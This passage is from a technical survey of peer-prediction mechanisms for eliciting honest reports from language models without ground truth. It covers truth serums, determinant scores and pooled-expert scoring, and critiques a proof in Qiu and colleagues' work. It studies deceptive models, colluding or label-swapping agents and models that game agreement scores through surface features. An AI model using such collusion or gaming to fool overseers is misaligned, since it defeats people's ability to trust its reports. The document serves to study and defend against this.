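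Witkowski and Parkes designed the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum to work with as few as three agents, A, B and C, provided there are only two possible signals. The mechanism takes B's forecast of "high" reports and moves it up if A reports "high" and down if A reports "low". It then pays A for how well the adjusted forecast predicts C's report and, separately, for A's own forecast. If B forecasts 0.41, for example, the adjusted forecast is 0.82 or 0, and under the quadratic scoring rule A prefers whichever is closer to its own belief. B's forecast already reflects B's signal, so A only has to consider which way its own signal would shift that forecast, which is up for "high" and down for "low".

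This reasoning fails with three signals, as Zhang shows with a counterexample. Suppose there are two equally likely states. In the first, the signals s1, s2 and s3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and in the second they have probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. An agent that sees s1 concludes that the second state is more likely. But s2 is more common than s1 in that state, so the agent does better to report s2.

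Zhang's own design, published with Yiling Chen in 2014, handles any finite number of signals. In the first round, every agent reports its signal. In the second, the mechanism shows agent A's report to agent B, and B forecasts the other agents' signals using its own signal and A's report. A's payment depends partly on how well B's forecast predicts the report of a third agent, C, so A wants B to have accurate information. The designer no longer needs to know the prior because B does the Bayesian updating. The mechanism instead requires two rounds, and learning a second signal must always change an agent's forecast.

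All three designs can fail if the agents' priors differ. The last section described an agent with a prior of 0.9 that sees "low" and then has almost the same beliefs about its peers as an agent with a prior of 0.5 that sees "high". If its peers all have priors of 0.5, it does better by reporting "high" in each of the three mechanisms. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum in a large group, it expects an information score of 0.08 from "high" and −0.36 from "low".

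### Agents that swap their labels

A designer who doesn't know the prior also can't tell honest agents from agents that have all swapped the same labels. Suppose two models each find 55% of the proofs in a collection valid. If both swap "valid" and "flawed" in their reports, the overseer sees 45% "valid" reports. Two honest models would produce the same pattern of reports on a mirror-image collection, in which each finds 45% valid, so the mechanism must pay both pairs the same.

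It follows that honesty can't pay strictly more than swapping in both collections. A swapping pair in either collection earns as much as an honest pair in the other. If honesty paid strictly more in both, the honest pair in the first collection would therefore earn more than the honest pair in the second, and also less, which is impossible.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that for any mechanism that doesn't know the prior, and any consistent relabelling, there is some prior under which the relabelling agents together earn at least as much as truthful ones. They also build a mechanism that does as well as this limit allows. It pays truthful agents as much as relabelling ones, and more than agents in any other equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy. It rewards each agent for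 agreeing with their peers and the group as a whole for disagreement, which disappears when agents collude.

Kong and Schoenebeck regard relabelling as unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination. Copies of one language model might coordinate more easily than strangers do, but the overseer needs very little information to catch them. If there are two signals, she only needs to know which is more common. She could also detect the swap with a few proofs whose validity she can check.

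### Forecasts before and after the signal

In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes let agents disagree about how many items are good and about how signals arise. The agents don't need to know one another's priors, and the designer doesn't need to know any. Each agent forecasts the probability that a peer will receive a "high" signal, once before receiving its own signal and once after. The mechanism records the agent's signal as "high" if the forecast rises and "low" if it falls. The mechanism pays each agent the sum of the scores of its two forecasts, measured against the signal recorded for the peer.

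Whether an agent raises or lowers its forecast reveals its signal under any prior that meets the conditions below. In the item example, an agent with a prior of 0.5 that sees "low" lowers its forecast from 0.55 to 0.41. An agent with a prior of 0.9 lowers its forecast from 0.75 to 0.66. The second forecast alone would be ambiguous, because an agent with a prior of 0.5 that sees "high" also forecasts 0.66. An agent has no reason to distort its forecasts, because the signal that the mechanism infers from them affects only other agents' payments.

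The proof requires that:

- the agent makes its first forecast before it receives its signal;
- there are only two possible signals;
- the agent thinks at least two states of the world are possible, with different chances of "high", and rules out neither signal in any state.

In a simpler version, agents report the signal itself in the second step instead of making a second forecast. The mechanism turns the first forecast y into (1 − 2δ)y + 2δ after a report of "high" and (1 − 2δ)y after "low", and scores the result with the quadratic rule. The designer must choose δ no larger than the gap between any agent's forecast after "high" and its forecast after "low". That gap is 0.25 for the agent with a prior of 0.5, but only 0.12 for the agent with a prior of 0.9.

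If the designer sets δ at 0.25, the second agent's forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.875 if it reports "high" and 0.375 if it reports "low". After seeing "low", the agent believes 0.66, which is closer to 0.875, so it reports "high". With δ at 0.1, the two values are 0.8 and 0.6. Its belief is now closer to the value for "low", so it reports honestly. The designer therefore still needs to know something about the agents' priors, namely how little a signal might move the most opinionated agent's belief.

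The required order of events is harder to arrange for a language model than for a traveller, who can make one forecast before staying in a hotel and another afterwards. A model's signal is its own answer, which it may form as soon as it reads the question. If it has already found a flaw in a proof before its first forecast, both of its honest forecasts are 0.41, and there is no change for the mechanism to use.

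An overseer can sometimes restore the order by withholding the proof until the model has answered the first question. Witkowski and Parkes suggest something similar for peer review, where a reviewer would give an opinion on the title and abstract before receiving the full paper. The overseer could also put the first question to a fresh copy of the model that has seen only a description of the proof. Neither method helps if the model learned the answer in training. For example, a model asked whether a certain drug damages the liver may already have its signal before anyone mentions the drug.

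### Many similar tasks in place of a prior

The designer doesn't need a prior if agents work on many similar tasks, because their reports on other tasks can serve as a baseline. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced a mechanism of this kind in 2013 for questions with two possible answers, and later authors generalised it under the name correlated agreement. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) gives the two-answer version, in which an agent earns 1 if its report on a task matches its peer's report on the same task, and loses 1 if it matches the peer's report on a different task.

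In the item example, two honest agents agree on the same item with probability 0.63 and across different items with probability 0.505, so each expects to earn the difference, 0.125. If both always say "high", they match in both comparisons and earn nothing.

The agent with a prior of 0.9, which lied under the original mechanism, is honest here. After seeing "low", it expects its peer to say "low" with probability 0.34 on the same item and 0.25 on another. It therefore expects to gain 0.09 from saying "low" and to lose 0.09 from saying "high". Its high prior makes it expect "high" more often on both items, so the effect largely cancels when one probability is subtracted from the other. The agent only has to believe that its own signal makes its peer more likely to receive the same one.

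Some shared assumptions remain. Agents must regard the tasks as interchangeable, so that every pair of signals comes from the same distribution. They must also use the same strategy for every task, basing each report only on their signal for that task. Under these assumptions and a somewhat stronger condition on the correlation, Feng and colleagues find only three kinds of equilibrium: both agents are honest, both swap their answers, or both give reports that carry no information.

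The theory also assumes that an agent knows nothing about a task except its signal. Suppose two models ignore each proof's content and say "valid" whenever the proof is longer than the median. Their answers always match on the same proof and match half the time on different proofs, so each model earns 0.5, four times what honest agents earn in the item example.

Kong's determinant-based score (2020) doesn't require the designer to know whether agents' signals tend to agree or disagree. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The mechanism splits the tasks into two batches and counts how often A and B gave each combination of answers in each batch. It puts each batch's four counts in a two-by-two matrix and takes the determinant, which is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of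 the two disagreement counts. The payment is the product of the two batches' determinants.

For example, suppose A and B judge two batches of ten proofs.

| Batch | Both "valid" | A "valid", B "flawed" | A "flawed", B "valid" | Both "flawed" | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10 |

Each model earns 14 × 10 = 140. If A had called every proof valid, the counts where A answered "flawed" would all be zero, making both determinants and the payment zero. If A had swapped all its answers, the determinants would be −14 and −10, and the payment would still be 140, consistent with the relabelling result.

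A partial lie lowers the expected payment. Suppose A reports truthfully when it finds no flaw but chooses its report by coin toss when it finds one. This halves the expected determinant of each batch, so A can expect only a quarter of the honest payment. In general, A's strategy multiplies each expected determinant by a factor between −1 and 1, which is 1 only for honesty and −1 only for always swapping the two reports. B's strategy contributes another factor, which A can't change. Honesty is therefore at least as good for A as any other strategy, whatever B does. If B's reports carry information about A's signals, honesty is strictly better than everything except always swapping.

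The score needs at least two agents and, for yes-or-no questions, at least four tasks. Chen and colleagues note that agents may hold different beliefs as long as the tasks are similar. They also assume that agents use the same strategy throughout and that their signals are independent given the true answer. They justify the independence assumption by running the models separately, but separate runs don't guarantee independent errors if the models have learned the same mistakes.

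### Agents that learn from their scores

The mechanisms so far assume that agents calculate their expected payments from a prior. A model in training doesn't need to do this calculation. It produces answers, the developer's rule scores them against its peers' answers, and an update makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore pushes the model towards whatever scores well given how often its peers actually give each answer.

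The original mechanism's payments assume that half the items are good. Under these payments, the agent with a prior of 0.9 expects to do better by saying "high" after seeing "low". But if half the items really are good and its peers are honest, saying "low" brings the smaller fine on average, and enough training will teach the agent to say it. If 90% of the items are good and the payments still assume half, saying "high" brings the smaller fine, and training will teach any model to say it, including one whose own prior is 0.5.

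For a model in training, the designer's prior has to match the real frequencies, and the model's own prior matters much less. The model's prior matters mainly at run time, if the model reasons about how an overseer will score its answer and adjusts the answer accordingly. If the peers are also learning, the frequencies change during training.

A learning agent's regret is the difference between what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned and what the agent earned. An agent has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent: Beyond the Common Prior* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) replaces assumptions about an agent's prior with assumptions about its regret. As Feng and colleagues summarise the result, a designer who faces the same agent repeatedly can also achieve no regret if the agent has little of what the paper calls counterfactual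 internal regret. This result covers only a single agent, whereas peer prediction needs several.

With several agents, having no regret does not ensure honesty. Feng and colleagues prove that for any mechanism that computes payments from a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret agents never settle on truthful reports. Under correlated agreement, for example, if B always says "high", every strategy earns A exactly zero, so A has no regret if it always says "high" as well.

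They then prove a positive result for a narrower family of learners. Two agents repeatedly judge new tasks under correlated agreement, and each chooses among four options: report the signal, swap it, always say "high" or always say "low". Each agent tracks what every option would have earned and favours those with higher totals. The totals for the two constant reports stay between −1 and 1, because an agent that repeats itself loses in one round what it gained in the round before. The totals for honesty and swapping add up to zero, so at any time at least one of them is zero or higher, and the agents keep trying it. Once both agents favour the same one of these two, its lead tends to grow.

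The published version of this theorem mistakenly omitted a condition, which a later correction adds. As one option's lead grows, the agent's probability of choosing anything else must fall fast enough that its integral over all leads is finite. A common learning rule, which chooses options with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their totals, meets this condition. Without the condition, the proof still shows that the probability of choosing the favoured option approaches 1, but the agents might never stop deviating occasionally.

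Under the theorem, two agents that always swap their answers count as truthful, because the mechanism can't distinguish them from honest ones. The theorem also applies only when there are two possible signals. The paper's simulations don't test it, because the simulated signals violate its assumption about correlation and agents that settle on uninformative reports also count as having converged.

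### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen and colleagues combine the determinant score with learning in a system for language models. A generator model answers questions, and three discriminator models each label every answer correct or incorrect. The discriminators earn determinant scores from one another's labels, and the system raises the probability of labels that would have increased those scores. It repeats this for ten iterations on groups of eight tasks, without changing the models' weights. The majority label serves as feedback for the generator, so the system needs no correct answers from outside.

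The paper proves that each model's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, T. The bound on average regret therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it to a tenth. The paper also gives a theorem that the discriminators' strategies converge to a unique truthful equilibrium.

These guarantees depend on where the models start. The proofs assume that strategies stay close to a truthful reference strategy, and that the expected score is concave in the strategy within this neighbourhood, so small improvements lead to the best point. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model fine-tuned to be truthful. The determinant score stays the same if all the discriminators swap their labels, so the equilibrium can be unique only within such a neighbourhood. The theorems therefore give more support for using the mechanism to keep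 honest models honest than for using it to make dishonest models honest.

In the experiments, all the models had about 7 billion parameters. The majority vote scored 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, against 78.0% for the best of four other methods. On MMLU, which covers exam questions in many subjects, it scored 70.7% against 60.0%. The individual discriminators improved as follows (accuracy in %):

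| Discriminator | ARC-Challenge, before → after | MMLU, before → after | GPQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.9 → 85.0 | 62.7 → 68.2 | 16.1 → 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.2 → 86.2 | 42.4 → 69.0 | 15.2 → 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 59.8 → 86.0 | 46.2 → 68.7 | 17.4 → 23.7 |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, every model stayed below the 25% expected from guessing.

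On the other two benchmarks, the weaker models improved greatly, and all three finished within about a percentage point of one another. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the models' different strengths and to scores that draw out information each model already has. But a model whose accuracy rises from 42% to 69% no longer gives the judgements it would have given on its own. If those judgements are its signal, the system has taught it to report something more accurate instead of its signal. The experiments also don't include discriminators rewarded only for agreeing with one another, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the determinant score.

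### Mechanisms that ignore beliefs

Some mechanisms make honesty the best choice whatever agents believe about one another. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the object at 10 can't do better than to bid 10. If the highest rival bid is 8, the bidder wins and gains 2. If it is 12, the bidder loses and avoids paying 12 for something worth 10. The bidder doesn't need a prior because the best bid is the same whatever rivals are likely to do.

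Bergemann and Morris's work on robust mechanism design examines what a designer can achieve without assuming she knows agents' beliefs about one another. Soumalias and colleagues apply truthful auctions to language models. Advertisers compete to influence a model's reply, and each does best by honestly reporting how much it values the possible replies.

These mechanisms elicit preferences. Bidders with different values want different things, so the designer can offer terms under which each type of bidder prefers to be honest. But a model that found a proof valid has the same preference as one that found it flawed, which is to get the larger reward regardless of the verdict.

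If the overseer wants honesty to be best whatever a model believes about its peer's report, the reward for "valid" must be at least as high as the reward for "flawed" for each report the peer might make. Otherwise, a model that found the proof valid might lie. By the same argument for a model that found a flaw, the reward for "flawed" must be at least as high as the reward for "valid". The two rewards must therefore always be equal, so the model has no incentive either way. The determinant score avoids this problem by restricting beliefs. It requires agents to think that the tasks are similar and that their signals are correlated.

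In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) study output agreement, the general form of the picture-labelling game from the first section, in which two players answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. Even without restrictions on what the players might know, the game has an equilibrium in which both give the answer that follows from their common knowledge. For example, they answer "lynx" if both can recognise a lynx but only one can recognise an Iberian lynx. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium with more specific answers unless it restricts what the players might know.

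Suppose A can tell valid proofs from flawed ones and B can't. B's reports then follow the same pattern whether a proof is valid or flawed, so the mechanism can't use them to check A's report. Any report that is best for A after finding a proof valid is also best after finding a flaw. This seriously limits the mechanism's use in overseeing advanced models, because an overseer most wants to learn what only the most capable model knows.

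Players may not even report what they both know. In a three-state example adapted from Waggoner and Chen, players A and B judge whether a proof is valid, and each earns 1 if their verdicts match. The proof is flawed in state 1, which has probability 0.40, and valid in states 2 and 3, which have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. A can tell only whether the state is 1, and B only whether it is 3. Both know these probabilities and what the other can tell.

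If B is honest, it says "flawed" in states 1 and 2, because it can't tell them apart and state 1 is more likely. When A knows that the proof is valid, it thinks state 2 is more likely than state 3, so it expects B to say "flawed". A therefore always says "flawed", and B's best response is to do the same. In state 3, both models call the proof flawed even though they both know it is valid. The two share a prior throughout this example. Waggoner and Chen show that when the question asks for an average instead of a verdict, the same chain of reasoning can lead players to the answer implied by their common knowledge.

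The designs that elicit private signals avoid this limit by restricting what agents may know or believe. The table lists the assumptions each design drops from the original mechanism and those it adds.

| Mechanism | Assumption dropped | Assumption added |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | The designer knows the prior | A large group, whose members also forecast one another's answers |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | The designer knows the prior | Two possible signals; at least three agents, who also make forecasts |
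| Zhang's two-round mechanism | The designer knows the prior | At least three agents; a second signal always changes an agent's forecast |
| Witkowski and Parkes, two forecasts | Agents share a prior; the designer knows it | Two possible signals; the first forecast comes before the signal |
| Witkowski and Parkes, forecast and signal | Agents share a prior; the designer knows it | As above, plus a known minimum effect of the signal on forecasts |
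| Correlated agreement, two answers | Agents share a prior; the designer knows it | Similar tasks; one strategy for all of them; positively correlated signals |
| Determinant score | Agents share a prior; the designer knows it | At least four similar tasks for yes-or-no questions; one strategy for all of them; a peer with correlated signals |
| Correlated agreement with learners (Feng and colleagues) | Agents reason from a prior and keep to one strategy | Many rounds of similar tasks; positively correlated signals; a particular family of learning rules |
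| Peer Elicitation Games (Chen and colleagues) | Agents reason from a prior | Similar tasks; strategies that stay close to truthful ones |
| Output agreement (Waggoner and Chen) | The designer knows the prior or how signals arise | None, but it elicits only common knowledge |
| Second-price auction | Any assumption about agents' beliefs | Agents have their own stake in the outcome, so it elicits preferences and not facts |

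## Can a large and varied pool of models replace the shared prior?

The mechanisms in the last section replace the shared prior with extra questions or extra tasks. Qiu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead use a large and varied pool of models. They argue that with enough models and enough variety, honesty stays nearly optimal even when the models' priors differ. Their proof has a gap, because at the crucial step it assumes that the answering model has the population's average prior. In their experiments, the score often separates honest answers from deceptive ones, but none of the experiments varies only the models' priors.

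### How the score works

Each round involves three models. The source gives the answer under evaluation, the target gives another answer to the same question, and the expert supplies probabilities. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where P stands for the expert's probabilities. The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. Every participant serves as source and as target with every other participant, and every expert scores every pair. Targets earn nothing, but a participant doesn't know in which role its answer will count. The expert earns the logarithm of each probability it gave to the target's answer, which is a proper scoring rule.

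In the example of good and bad items, an expert with a prior of 0.5 puts the probability that the target will say "low" at 0.45 before seeing the source's report, and at 0.589 after the source reports "low". If the target then says "low", the source earns log(0.589/0.45), or 0.27 nats, using natural logarithms. A source that shares this prior and has seen "low" expects to earn 0.039 nats by reporting honestly and to lose 0.094 nats by saying "high".

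With language models, each answer is several hundred words long. The expert reads three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then the new question with the source's answer. The program calculates the probability that the expert assigns to the target's exact answer to the new question, both with and without the source's answers. Most of each answer is reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score more than the final verdict does.

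In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues had already used a language model in this way to score written reviews. They assume that reviewers share a prior, which the designer needn't know, and prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are accurate enough. On reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, the average score fell when they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, and fell further when they used one by GPT-3.5.

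### The theorem with a shared prior

In Theorem 1, Qiu and colleagues assume a shared prior and show that honest reporting by all participants and experts is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff.

To see where the proof uses the assumption, suppose the source's real answer is x and it considers giving y instead. For one target and one expert, its expected gain from honesty is

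Σₐ P(a | x) log [P(a | x) / P(a | y)],

where the sum runs over the target's possible answers a. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two forecasts, and it is never negative. In the item example it is 0.133 nats for a source that has seen "low".

P has two jobs in this formula. The P(a | x) in front of the logarithm is the source's own belief about the target, while the probabilities inside the logarithm belong to the expert. If the source's beliefs are Q instead, the gain becomes

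Σₐ Q(a | x) log [P(a | x) / P(a | y)],

which can be negative. Honesty then costs the source something, even if everyone else is honest.

### The theorem without one

In Theorem 2, every participant and every expert has its own prior, drawn independently from one distribution over priors. The agents know this distribution and also the priors that the experts actually have. The mechanism averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, which is a small change to the score. With probability 1 − δ, honesty is then an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no agent expects to gain more than ε by deviating, provided that the number of experts and the number of participants are each at least

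(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ).

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly participants' answers are related. If I₀ = 2, then under any prior in the population, learning one participant's answer changes the probability of another's by at most a factor of e², about 7.4. L₀ limits disagreement between priors. If L₀ = 2, the probabilities that any two agents assign to a participant's giving a particular answer differ by at most the same factor.

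If both bounds are 2, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the question has four possible answers, the formula requires 640 × log 120, or about 3,060, experts and the same number of participants. An ε of 0.1 is not strict, since honesty has an advantage of only about 0.13 nats in the item example.

Qiu and colleagues mention all texts of fewer than 1,024 characters as a possible set of answers. There are about 10²¹⁵⁶ of these, which raises the requirement to about 3.2 million experts and as many participants, even if both bounds stay at 2. The bounds would probably be larger, because two models whose log-probabilities for a text differ by 0.1 nats per token (a word or part of one) differ by 40 nats over 400 tokens. With both bounds at 40, the requirement is about 64 million of each.

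The training experiment had four participants and one expert. The most varied pool had six participants, an honest and a deceptive version of each of three models from different developers. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover any of these experiments, but smaller pools may still work because the theorem gives a sufficient size, not a necessary one.

The required number may also be wrong. The appendix gives a term from the proof as 16L₀/ε² × log(L₀/ε² + 1/δ), but the theorem has ε instead of ε². In the four-answer example, the appendix's version of this term alone comes to about 17,300. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a random sample's average is far from the population's. Sample sizes derived from that inequality normally grow with 1/ε², so the appendix's version is more plausible.

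### A gap in the proof

The objection in this subsection is an original analysis. It does not come from the literature, and nobody has reviewed it independently.

Qiu and colleagues begin their proof by assuming that the source's prior equals the population's average prior. The pooled forecast of many experts is also close to a population average, so the source and the pool effectively share a prior and the argument of Theorem 1 applies. They then try to remove the assumption about the source by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the sum over targets. But every term in that sum is an expectation under the same source's prior, so adding targets doesn't move that prior closer to the average.

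Suppose nearly all models start from a prior of 0.5, and one in a thousand starts from 0.9. The pooled experts forecast a peer's "high" at 0.664 after a report of "high" and at 0.411 after "low". A source with the prior of 0.9 that has seen "low" puts the probability at 0.66. Its expected gain from saying "high" is

0.66 × log(0.664/0.411) + 0.34 × log(0.336/0.589) ≈ 0.126 nats.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so a pool of three million gives the same result as a pool of three thousand, though it contains more such sources.

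The honest equilibrium claimed in Theorem 2 is only "ex ante", which could mean before the source has seen its signal. At that point the source gives "low" a probability of 0.25, so it expects to gain 0.031 nats by planning to say "high" whatever it sees. Honesty therefore still counts as an ε-equilibrium when ε is 0.1. But the theorem is supposed to hold for any ε, given a large enough pool, and in this case no pool achieves an ε below 0.031.

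"Ex ante" could also mean before an agent knows its own prior. Suppose that half of all models start from 0.9 and half from 0.1. Both bounds hold easily, since I₀ is 0.31 and L₀ is 0.96. The pooled forecasts are 0.597 after "high" and 0.488 after "low". An agent choosing a reporting rule before learning its prior would choose to report honestly, because averaging the two priors gives the same beliefs as a prior of 0.5. Once the agents know their priors, none of them reports honestly. Those at 0.9 say "high" whatever they see and those at 0.1 always say "low", so an overseer would learn each model's prior but nothing about the item.

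An agent that knows the whole distribution of priors might also decide that its own prior, being drawn by chance, deserves no special weight, and adopt the average instead. If all agents did this, honesty would be optimal, but only because they would share a prior again.

A smaller problem is that the mechanism takes the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, but the proof defines the population's average as a geometric mean. In the evenly split population, the geometric means of the forecasts after "high" are 0.57 for another "high" and 0.36 for a "low". These add up to 0.93, so they don't form a probability distribution, and the gap doesn't shrink as the number of experts grows. Using arithmetic means throughout wouldn't fully repair the step, because averaging the experts' forecasts gives a different result from forecasting with their average prior. In this population, the average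 prior gives forecasts of 0.664 and 0.411, while the averages of the experts' forecasts are 0.597 and 0.488.

Pooling helps sources with moderate priors, but sources with extreme priors still have reason to lie. For example, a source with a prior of 0.5 believes 0.664 after seeing "high". If it faces a single expert with a prior of 0.9, that expert will forecast 0.78 if told "high" and 0.66 if told "low", so the source lies to get the forecast closer to its own belief. The same source is honest when it faces the evenly split pool.

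All of this applies only to models that reason from their own beliefs. For a model in training, the pooled forecasts only have to match how often its peers actually give each answer, and adding experts improves that match if their errors cancel out.

### Independent draws

Theorem 2 also requires that the priors be independent draws from one population. Many language models share a base model or were trained on much the same text, and a thousand fine-tuned versions of one model are closer to one independent draw than to a thousand. If the priors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, averaging m experts reduces the random error only as much as averaging m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, averaging 3,060 experts reduces it about as much as averaging ten independent ones.

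Common ancestry also brings models' priors closer together, so it may reduce the disagreement that the pool is meant to handle. This helps only if the source belongs to the same family. A pool of closely related models can agree on a forecast that is badly wrong under the prior of a model from another developer.

Participants and experts must also come from the same population. In most of the experiments, the experts were deliberately much smaller than the participants, and a model with 135 million parameters seems unlikely to have a prior typical of models with 8 billion.

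### Restoring honesty through training

For the experiments, Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 subjects from existing tests and rewrote them to require free-form answers. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of their size. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge model's grades recovered less, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or a 7B Mistral model. Training a normal Llama model on the peer-prediction scores changed it little.

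The expert very probably didn't share the participants' prior, since SmolLM and Llama come from different developers, but its scores were still useful. The experiment can't show what happens when participants differ from one another, because all of them were copies of one model. Three of the four were also honest, so an honest answer usually had more answers similar to it than a deceptive one did.

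### Experts of different sizes

In separate tests, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguish honest participants from copies told to deceive. Weaker experts often produced scores that separated the two better, and the method still worked when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this with the example of a juror and an informant. A capable juror can work out the answer alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror relies on the informant, so false testimony does more damage and lowers the informant's score more.

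The trend persisted in the pool of six participants from three developers. It also appeared with MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive. The six-participant test comes closest to testing differing priors, because models from different developers probably start from different probabilities. But nobody measured those differences, so the result shows that the score can tolerate some variety, but not how much.

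Another comparison used three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B as participants. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome are always low, and that the correlation rises to 0.50 when they average scores and accuracy by subject. That explains why the figures are small but not why the sign changes. The comparison with a juror doesn't explain the sign change either, since it implies a correlation near zero for strong experts. The 7B judge has the best figure in the table, so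 an overseer with a judge about as capable as the participants would do better to use that judge.

Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several candidate experts on a small set of questions with known answers and choosing the best. This removes the most serious part of the risk only if the expert that does best on questions people can check also does best on the ones they can't.

The choice of expert matters. For each of six experts and each participant model, they counted how often the honest copy of the participant outscored the deceptive one; guessing would give 50%. The figures range from 44%, for Qwen2.5-3B scoring Qwen2.5-7B, to 81%, for Qwen2.5-7B scoring Qwen2.5-1.5B. Experts smaller than the participants averaged 73% and larger ones 65%, in line with the trend above. But two experts of about the same size, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, averaged 74% and 62%, so size is a poor guide to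 which expert will work.

These figures also allow a rough check on whether the score works because the participants share a prior with the expert. If so, the expert should do best when the participants are copies of itself. In those six pairings the honest copy won 63% of the time on average, compared with 69% in the other thirty. Mistral-7B and SmolLM-360M each had their worst result with their own copies. Six models are too few to be conclusive, and there is no capability gap to exploit when the expert is the same size as the participants. Still, nothing here suggests that the method works because of a shared prior.

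### Sciences and other subjects

The scores tracked accuracy more closely in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.66 across 123 combinations of a model and a scientific or technical subject, compared with 0.33 across 132 combinations from other subjects. Deceptive answers also tended to be easier to detect in scientific subjects.

Qiu and colleagues hypothesize, but don't test, that models' priors differ less on scientific questions, which would lower L₀ and make a small pool sufficient. This would be the most direct link between their theory and their results, and their method already produces much of the data needed to test it. Each expert assigns a probability to every target's answer before it sees the source's, so one could check whether these probabilities differ less across experts in physics than in law. The results may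 also have other explanations. For example, a chain of reasoning in mathematics leaves fewer ways to continue, so a correct solution may be a better guide to the text of another correct solution.

### When most participants deceive

Both theorems assume that the other participants are honest. To see what happens when some are not, Qiu and colleagues instructed one, two or three of four Llama-3.1-8B participants to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored below the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones.

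The much weaker SmolLM-360M did better as an expert. Honest participants still scored higher when half of all participants were deceptive, and the results became mixed only with three deceivers out of four. Qiu and colleagues also calculated what each participant would have scored by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. By this measure, honesty led to a higher score on average in every case, including three deceivers out of four. They describe protection against collusion as an unsolved problem.

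These results concern the participants' strategies, not their priors. All four participants were copies of the same model, but Mistral's scores still went wrong. The deceivers followed the same instructions without coordinating, and that was enough to make their false answers useful for predicting one another.

Qiu and colleagues think two further results validate Theorem 2. Scores predicted honesty better with more participants, and groups of experts tended to beat their best member. Both results would also be expected if everyone shared a prior, because averaging over more targets and experts reduces noise. Adding experts helped most when each expert's weight was inversely proportional to its size, and some other weights made larger groups worse. A direct test would vary how far the priors differ, for example by giving models conflicting background statistics, and check whether honesty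 returns as the pool grows.

### Work since then

Several papers from 2026 use related scores, though none of those discussed here repeats these experiments or examines Theorem 2. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has three small models from different families answer mathematics questions in turn, with the last model seeing all the earlier answers. Each earlier model calculates how much its answer raises the probability it gives to the final answer. If the increase is small, the model receives a larger training update. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Each model supplies its own probabilities, so there is no separate expert whose prior could differ. However, there is no proof that honesty is optimal under this method.

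Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use one model instead of a varied pool. They sample a group of answers to the same prompt and score them with the Bayesian Truth Serum. They argue that the group automatically shares a prior because all the answers come from the same weights and prompt. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. They note that the method targets the model's beliefs, which may be false.

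Mytsyk and colleagues' comparison of four mechanisms also suggests that theorems about honesty are a poor guide to what works in training. Truth-telling is an equilibrium in all four, but two versions of the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum failed to reduce the model's deference to users. The two mechanisms that succeeded give higher rewards for rarer answers. Mytsyk and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture because they tested just four mechanisms on one set of questions.

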